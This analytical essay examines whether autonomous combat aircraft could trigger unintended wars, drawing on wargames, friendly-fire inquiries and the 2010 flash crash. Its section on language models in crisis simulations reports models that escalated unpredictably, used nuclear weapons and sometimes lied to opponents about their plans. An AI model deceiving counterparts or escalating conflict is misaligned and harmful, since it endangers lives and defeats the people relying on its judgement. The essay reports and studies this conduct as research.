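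The result depends heavily on how much the slower side loses. If A spreads out its aircraft so that waiting alone is worth 1 point instead of 0, it needs only 50 per cent confidence that its rival will wait too. If its patrols stay so far back that an operator has more than a minute to decide, waiting alone may be almost as good as delegating, say 1.9 points, and 9 per cent confidence is enough. But if a government thinks that being the only one to delegate is worth 5 points, more than mutual restraint, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will delegate whatever it expects from its rival, so reassurance cannot solve the problem.

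Robert Work warned in March 2016 that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider its own restraint. This was an early official version of the stag hunt. American and British officials now make much the same argument. NDTV reports that the revised targeting doctrine gives the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons American forces may need "completely autonomous systems". In its memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

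The evidence for this picture of the rivals is uneven. Russia has apparently used one-way drones that choose their own targets. In published accounts of China's GJ-11, operators identified the target and decided to attack, although state television would have been unlikely to report the opposite. Claims that rivals are unscrupulous can also be self-fulfilling. A Chinese planner who learns that American forces may adopt completely autonomous systems has good reason to lower his own estimate of *p*.

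The United States has so far resisted pressure to delegate firing authority to its combat aircraft, and reliability seems to be a large part of the reason. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, finds that military drones still need much attention from pilots, and that trust in the systems will determine how widely the forces use them. He expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most barriers to adoption, but not all, because some technical and industrial problems take time to solve. A serious crisis would fall between peacetime and total war, so restraint in 2026 is weak evidence of how commanders would behave in one.

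Commanders' wish for control also discourages them from letting aircraft fire without an order. A general who cannot predict what a patrol will do cannot use it to send a careful signal. The Chinese Communist Party insists on its command of the armed forces and probably dislikes weapons that can start a fight without an order. However, the same insistence could lead to rigid orders written in advance if the Party's leaders trust software more than local officers.

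Other states object mainly for legal and moral reasons. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that governments negotiate a binding agreement on human control. None of them faces a rival with a fleet of armed jets, so they give up little by showing restraint, and their example is weak evidence for or against Work's prediction. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch answers, in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, that smaller states created the norms against landmines and cluster munitions and that major powers eventually followed them.

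Her legal argument rests on the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. It is strong for a drone over a town, but two fleets of drones over the sea could start a war without breaching either duty. A government might therefore satisfy its lawyers and still field a dangerous system.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

The United States faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons in the 1950s. A Soviet surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications before he could give an order. In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons for air defence, and in May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation that applied when an attack left no time for the president or a successor to decide. This allowed retaliation and also gave the Soviet Union less reason to think it could win by destroying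 Washington first.

The detailed instructions of 1959 gave the authority only to certain senior commanders, who had to try to reach the president if time allowed. They also stressed that nobody should assume the authority because of an accident or false information. Retaliation was to follow a nuclear attack on the United States, which would leave much plainer evidence than a flash on an infrared sensor. An air force could copy that safeguard by forbidding its jets to fire until a missile had destroyed one of them. It would lose at least one aircraft in a real attack, but sun glint alone could not cause its jets to fire.

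Eisenhower relied on experienced officers who could question a report and telephone another headquarters. Software with seconds to act can compare sensors but can do little else to question its orders, so its orders matter more. Even senior officials can lose sight of what they have ordered. Until October 1968, US instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the country was attacked and the president was dead or out of reach, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. President Lyndon Johnson changed the instructions after his advisers pointed this out.

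## Wargames, survey experiments and simulations with language models

Official rules set out who may fire, but they cannot show how officers would use that authority in a crisis. Researchers have tried to find out using invented crises. In a wargame, players make decisions for imaginary forces and face the consequences. In a survey experiment, many people each read a short scenario and choose a response, and the researchers change a detail for some of them to see whether it affects their choices. More recently, researchers have also had language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, play the part of governments.

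### RAND's game with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which autonomous forces met in a crisis. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast. In the scenario, China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power. All four countries had artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons.

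The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on it much. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched the exercise, then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

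China next used submarines, AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The two allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets withdrew out of range after taking damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

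RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the players' moves point at least as strongly to two other causes. The players misread each other, as when the Americans could not work out why an AI would send one destroyer to one port. They also found it easy to attack uncrewed craft, and China probably did not expect to lose a submarine and its crew over a cargo ship and some drones. People decided to sink that submarine, and nothing in the account suggests that they had only seconds to decide. The game therefore supports the claim that autonomous forces can draw states into a fight neither side planned, but it is weaker evidence that they can cause a flash war.

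Wong said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She said "it was a different game" once people had died.

RAND also found that players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. If a government switches its fleet to automatic fire and tells its opponent, it threatens a war that it might not be able to stop, much like the shared risk that Schelling described. If it doesn't tell the opponent, the opponent may not notice, because a change in software settings isn't visible from outside. China's lack of reaction to the exercise could mean that it missed the message, or that it understood the message and did not care.

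According to the Sasakawa account, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and mostly machines were exposed to attack, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines made the decisions and mostly people were exposed, as on the Chinese side. If two uninhabited fleets had permission to fire, machines would make the decisions, which is more dangerous, but machines would also be the targets, which is less dangerous. In the game, the safer approach had the disadvantage of leaving the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

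All this comes from one game. Different players might have ignored the cargo ship or spared the submarine, and without repeating the game, nobody can know how often the crisis would have ended in a missile attack. The autonomous weapons were imaginary, so people decided how the weapons would behave. Most of the forces were ships and submarines. The uncrewed aircraft in the Sasakawa account hunted submarines or helped enforce China's blockade, and the account mentions no air patrols watching each other at short range.

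### How officers respond to losing a drone

In 2015, Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey destroyed a Russian drone, but a month later, when Turkey destroyed a crewed jet, Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) whether the absence of a crew could explain the difference. He ran a simpler game several times, changing only whether the aircraft had a crew.

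He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team played an American planning cell that had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond to an incident. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft with a similar role, and that all four people on board had died.

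| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Spoke of punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone joked about it. One suggested sending Katunia a bill, and the same team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to prevent further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions or a show of force. Among the players who had lost a crew, an Army colonel said "The gloves are off," but these players also tried to limit the damage. One team chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another chose to hit aircraft hangars, hoping to kill few people.

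Seven teams are too few for a precise estimate. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. This is fairly convincing evidence that the type of aircraft made a difference. The size of the difference is much less certain, because even if half of all such teams would strike after losing a drone, all four teams in the drone group would hold back one time in 16.

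Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived, so the difference was not due only to a pilot's death.

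Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks than they would in a real crisis because games carry no real consequences. That makes the restraint of the drone teams more believable and the eagerness of the other teams somewhat less so. His players also faced a script rather than an opponent who could retaliate. They were Americans with military backgrounds, whereas a politician who has to think about voters would often make the final decision.

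The result is hard to apply to new combat jets because the aircraft lost was a Predator, an old propeller-driven model that cost about $4 million. One player joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force retire it. An officer on another team said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft the United States could send special forces or bomb the wreckage. A stealthy jet with secret software would be closer to that description. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken as losses add up, and sooner for a state with a small fleet. A salvo that destroyed 15 of a fleet's 20 aircraft in a minute would be a very different loss from that of one Predator.

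Restraint after a loss can also encourage the next attack. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. His dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), concludes that the spread of drones will make military confrontations more frequent but that these are unlikely to escalate. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) maintains this view.

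Whether drones make war less likely depends on how many confrontations they lead to and how often those confrontations escalate. Suppose crewed patrols would lead to ten confrontations in a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of growing into serious fighting, so that one serious fight is expected. If drones cut that chance to 2 per cent, fewer serious fights are expected as long as there are fewer than 50 confrontations. With 60, the expected number rises to 1.2. No experiment has measured either quantity for uninhabited combat aircraft.

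### Why restraint after a loss does not refute RAND

RAND's players escalated after attacks on uncrewed targets and Lin-Greenberg's did not, but the two studies examined different parts of a crisis. Lin-Greenberg studied what people do when they learn of a loss and have half an hour to discuss it, while RAND studied what happens when machines react to each other before people can hold such a discussion. In an exchange between two automated fleets, most of the missiles would have been fired before anyone met to decide whether a lost drone was worth a war.

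His finding applies after that first minute. It suggests that a government that had lost only machines might accept an explanation or settle for a protest, so a skirmish between two fleets could end there. That would weaken one step in Altmann and Sauer's argument, the one from the first shots to a war. The finding would be much less reassuring if crewed fighters were flying with the drones, as the United States plans.

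The results of RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's wargames are also more alike than their endings. In RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft because it thought this carried little risk, and the same temptation appeared in his other wargame. The crisis became much worse only after people died. One of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams also planned to protect future drones with fighter escorts and threatened to use force if there was another attack. If Katunia had fired at the next drone, it might have hit the pilot of an escort.

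An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Lin-Greenberg's results reveal little about how automation changes the risks leaders take beforehand, and that the consequences of undetected errors matter more than their number. This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who uses his study to show that armed drones are safe, but it does not undermine his narrower finding that officers are provoked less by losing a machine than by losing a crew.

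### Trusting a warning and handing over the decision

If a person has to approve each shot, safety depends on how reliably that person rejects false alarms. In the earlier example, one fleet's sensors produced 1.7 false alarms a day. An operator who wrongly approved one in 20 of them would fire by mistake about every 12 days, compared with about every 19 months for an operator who wrongly approved one in 1,000.

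In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries followed advice from either a human analyst or an AI system when identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

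The pattern suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it might replace suspicion with misplaced confidence. But the participants were members of the public answering questions at no risk to themselves. Professional operators know their equipment better, although they may also have come to trust it after months of correct readings. The experiment cannot show how often such an operator would approve a false alarm when a missile might arrive in 20 seconds.

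The Forge cites research showing that people become worse at noticing rare faults when their job changes from controlling a machine to watching it. Its example is the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which killed 101 people after the crew, busy trying to fix an indicator light, did not notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent. An officer who supervises four jets through weeks of quiet patrols would have a similar monitoring job.

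Other experiments concern whether fear of a rival's machines would lead governments to delegate firing authority. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a wargame that researchers at the Washington think tank ran with experienced security professionals. The balance of AI capabilities between the two sides seemed unlikely to change how much escalation risk the players perceived. This is mild evidence against the idea that a faster rival will by itself frighten a government into hasty decisions. However, players' perception of general risk in a wargame may not predict what a commander does when enemy jets are 30 kilometres away.

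CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that the expert players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to agree to them or broke its word. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government that doubts its rival's restraint abandons its own. The players instead saw a benefit in acting alone, which is consistent with the calculation that one side can shorten a chain of reactions without the other's help. But an air force gives up much less by following a rule for avoiding collisions than by ordering its aircraft to hold fire, and the players' advice does not show that they would have accepted an order to hold fire.

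*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which teams of national security experts managed a fictional crisis between the United States and China. American forces had a new autonomous weapon with an automatic-fire option, which let them delegate the decision to fire. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. They then gave the same crisis to language models and compared the models' answers with the experts'.

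### Language models in crisis games

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight imaginary countries, each run by a language model. They tested five models in scenarios that began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

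That study had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, 107 in the first version of their study and 214 in a later one. People and models broadly agreed on what to do but differed considerably in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results depended on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out an imaginary discussion among the players. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A language model therefore seems a poor substitute for a human team when researchers want to know how different commanders would behave.

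A wargame at George Mason University found almost the opposite problem, an AI that may have been too cautious. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human team and an AI each played the US National Security Council. The human council decided not to defend the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu by force, but it sent escorted ships through China's blockade and warned that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. A single outcome for each council could easily be due to chance, but it shows why counting aggressive moves is a poor way to measure safety, since a cautious move may either calm an opponent or invite an attack.

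By 2025 researchers were comparing models across much larger sets of questions. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues wrote 400 foreign-policy scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* and found large differences between models. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Such tests can compare many models with few resources, but because the models answer each question separately, the results show little about how two decision-makers would react to each other over time.

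In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, studied that interaction by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model signalled an action and then chose one to take, from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two could differ. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more severe one.

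At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and sometimes lied about their own plans. Opponents responded to threats more often by escalating than by giving way. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

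Payne also found that conflict accelerated when both models treated each other's threats as credible, whereas deterrence theory usually holds that credible threats encourage caution. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results do not establish that models are more warlike than people. No human teams played the same 21 games, and a nuclear crisis scenario with a ladder of nuclear options makes nuclear use a natural subject from the start. A model can also infer that nobody will die. The models in Rivera's study, whose game covered a wider range of situations, used nuclear weapons far less often, so the game's design may explain much of the difference. Newer models may behave differently again.

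Payne's 95 per cent is not an estimate of how often two fleets would start shooting, because a language model playing a government works differently from an aircraft's control software. The model takes a written description of a crisis and produces an answer, usually after a long chain of reasoning about politics. A combat jet's software uses radar and infrared data to estimate what other aircraft are doing, then follows rules that officers approved beforehand. It does not need to consider a rival leader's reputation, and its designers can program it not to fire.

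The language-model studies are more relevant to decisions made after a skirmish than during one. If leaders asked such a model whether the loss of twelve aircraft was an accident, its tendency to answer threats with stronger threats could affect their decision, especially if their staff trusted it too much. They would still have time to disregard its advice, while an operator facing a missile 20 seconds away might not.

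### Simulating two automated fleets

None of these studies ran the control programs of two opposing fleets against each other, although that would be the most direct experimental test of the argument. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, but these were ground vehicles in a battle that had already begun. The programs in DARPA's dogfighting trials did fight each other, but only one against one, and the opponent was always known to be an enemy.

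A better test would start with two patrols under orders to keep the peace. Separate teams would write the software for each side without seeing the other's. The organisers would then feed one aircraft a false missile warning and record every turn, radar change and shot that followed. They could repeat the test with different distances and rules to measure *m*, the average number of reactions that each reaction provokes, instead of assuming it. They could also add human operators with realistic control delays and see how often the operators stopped an exchange in time.

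Even a large simulation could leave a serious risk undetected. If the organisers fed the two fleets 1,000 false alarms and neither fired, the true chance of a shot could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per alarm. At 3.5 false alarms a day between the two fleets, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one mistaken exchange in a month-long crisis could then be as high as 27 per cent. The organisers would need about 31,000 alarms without a shot to lower the upper limit for the month to 1 per cent, and the result would apply only to the two programs tested. A software update on either side, or a kind of false alarm that the organisers had not imagined, could change it.

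## Automated systems in operation: mistaken firings and runaway interactions

Armed forces have used automated air defences since the 1980s, and crews operating some of these systems have fired at aircraft that posed no threat. The inquiries into those shootings are the best evidence of how sensors, software and people fail together. But most of the victims were on the same side as the shooter and did not fire back, so the inquiries provide little evidence of how two hostile systems would react to each other. The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another out of control comes from the American stock market.

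### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery was protecting ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, explains that Patriot units had no general air-defence role in that war. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

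At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A symbol on an air-defence battery's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen in the Tornado.

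The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake to several largely unrelated faults. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes, which might still have identified the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

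The battery's crew decided to fire. They had about one minute to decide, more than twice the 25 seconds the operator had in the earlier example of two fleets 30 kilometres apart. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged a real ballistic missile the day before.

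DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. Permission to fire in self-defence seems a limited delegation of authority, but it allowed the crew to kill two allies without breaking a rule.

On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the battery notified its headquarters, which also designated the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles, which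 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The batteries' agreement was weak evidence because they used the same type of equipment, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. Scharre describes the last step differently in *Army of None*. In his account, the headquarters told the battery only to ready its launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired without a further command. If he is right, this is the only recent shooting described here in which software determined when to fire.

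Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 52 per cent. The error rate per flight was far lower, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each aircraft lost this way. Real targets were so rare that even this very low rate meant nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. In a crisis before any fighting had started, there would be no real targets, so every shot would be a mistake.

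Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated the Patriot step by step, and by 2003 its operators mostly supervised a computer, but nobody had worked out whether they could do this reliably. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Neither software updates nor training fully fixed the problem, and the Army's habits encouraged "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

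The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but it also recognised that a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic operation that had been so poorly suited to Iraq. The Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. An air force that expects a mass attack therefore has good reason to want automation, even if its aircraft will spend nearly all their time among flights that pose no threat.

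The board's third case occurred on 24 March, when a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. A warning sounded in the cockpit, and the pilot, believing that an enemy battery was about to shoot, fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Of the incidents in that war, this one most resembles the start of a feedback loop, because the target took a defensive system's routine reaction for an attack. It ended after one shot; the battery did not fire back, and both units answered to commanders who could tell them what had happened.

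### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes gave correct information, unlike those that people trusted in the Patriot cases. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The official American inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The airliner was climbing along a commercial route and its transponder was sending a civilian code.

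The crew came to believe an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking. One operator reported a military code associated with F-14s. Fogarty thought the operator had probably picked it up from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment set to interrogate the area around the airport while the airliner flew away. A sailor checked a civilian timetable but missed the flight. As the Airbus approached, operators called out that it was descending and gaining speed, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet (3,700 metres). It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and they killed everyone on board.

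Fogarty suspected that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The equipment made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude and an operator had to compare changing numbers on a small display. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

An automatic rule that required an attacking aircraft to descend might have held fire that morning, which supports the argument that machines can be slower to fire than frightened people. But a similar rule helped to kill the Tornado's crew because their ordinary descent matched it. The crew of the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds, much longer than the crew of a threatened jet would have, and used part of that time to collect more evidence for a mistaken belief.

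This is also a rare case in which the victims belonged to an adversary. The mistaken shot killed 290 people but did not lead to a wider war. Iran called the shooting deliberate and took the United States to the International Court of Justice, where the two settled in 1996, but it did not respond with open military force. About two weeks after the shooting, it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted and much weaker than the United States, so a better-armed state might have acted differently.

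### Recent cases, 2024 to 2026

On 22 December 2024, after hours of attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how one pilot saw a missile launch, assumed its target was a drone or cruise missile, and then watched it turn towards the jet. The jet's crew ejected and survived. According to Task & Purpose, a missile nearly hit the other jet, and the cruiser tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing.

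Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that USS Gettysburg fired its two missiles within about a minute, and that the Navy's investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable. Faulty equipment contributed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists problems with identification friend or foe (IFF), radar and Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share what they detect. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy put more weight on people, blaming too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues stepping in when somebody is about to make a mistake.

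On 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". But according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, whose account is retold in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 mistook the Americans for enemies during an Iranian drone attack and hit them with three missiles. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) adds that investigators were also looking at whether ground-based systems had played a part. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has since listed all three aircraft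 as friendly-fire losses.

If the sources are right, a person with little help from automation made the most damaging of these recent mistakes. It should be counted as one error rather than three, because a single wrong identification covered the whole formation. Software could repeat the mistake on a larger scale. If one program wrongly classified a group of 12 aircraft as hostile and shared the result over a data link, every armed jet in the fleet would have the same false information at once.

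An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, but the evidence about the crash is still too limited to use. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reported an inquiry, and Sega's *Американският F-16 е свален от "приятелски огън"* relayed a report by Air & Space Forces Magazine that another American fighter had probably hit the aircraft. CENTCOM had not established the cause.

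Russia lost an S-70 Okhotnik, an uninhabited combat aircraft, on 5 October 2024. Video from the Donetsk region shows a missile travelling from one jet to another, and Ukrainian forces later found the wreckage of the S-70 on their side of the front. The usual explanation is that its operators had lost control and a Russian fighter destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, though Russia has never confirmed this. The incident was probably not a case of mistaken identity.

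An armed drone that drifts across the front in a war mainly embarrasses its owner, but one that drifts across a tense border could look like the first aircraft of a raid. Its owner could shoot it down, as Russia apparently did, but only if a fighter were close enough to catch it. The other side might also misread a missile flying towards the border.

Apart from the S-70, these shootings took place amid real fighting, when crews had good reason to expect an attack. They are strong evidence that sensors and people produce false alarms and that a person in the loop often fails to stop them. They offer little evidence that software would start a fight without an order, because people decided to fire in every case except perhaps the F/A-18 in 2003. Crews on a quiet border would probably demand more proof before firing, but they would also have less practice at telling a real attack from a false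 one.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that had already lost about 4 per cent that day fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. In a joint report that September, two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the start of these events to an investment fund selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices.

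| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program begins to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders begin to sell too, and the futures price drops about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer halts futures trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price steadies and then rises |
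| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. This raised the trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program therefore sold faster, which left the other programs with more contracts to get rid of. The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas it had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

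In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program kept setting its price at 1.27 times the rival's, while the rival's program kept setting its own just below the first seller's. Each program did what its owner had told it to do, and the problem came from their interaction. Altmann and Sauer predict the same kind of harmful interaction between two fleets of uninhabited combat aircraft, even if their software works perfectly.

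The five-second pause gave buyers time to return, which ended the fall, but only in the futures market. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, and with so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The exchange's owner, CME, disputed the regulators' emphasis on the fund, objecting that the program had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, or placing large orders that he never meant to carry out, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash remains uncertain. An air force might similarly fly a mock attack to provoke an opponent's software.

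### From trading programs to opposing fleets

Scharre pointed out that markets have an authority that can stop everyone at once, while opposing fleets do not. Each air force would therefore have to build any pause into its own weapons. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, but an air force cannot bring back a missile or a dead pilot.

The third protection is practice. Trading programs interact on about 250 days a year, and their owners learn from small failures, though the lessons can be incomplete. After 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. There were nearly 1,300 of these pauses on 24 August 2015, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. Two fleets of uninhabited aircraft might have no earlier failures to learn from.

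Rare contact has an advantage too, because it gives the fleets fewer chances to fail. If a market crash like the one in 2010 happened once in ten years, the risk would be about one in 2,500 on any trading day. Two fleets with the same daily risk would have about a 1 per cent chance of a runaway exchange in a month-long crisis. There is no reason to think their daily risk would be the same, and it could be much higher if their programs had never interacted before.

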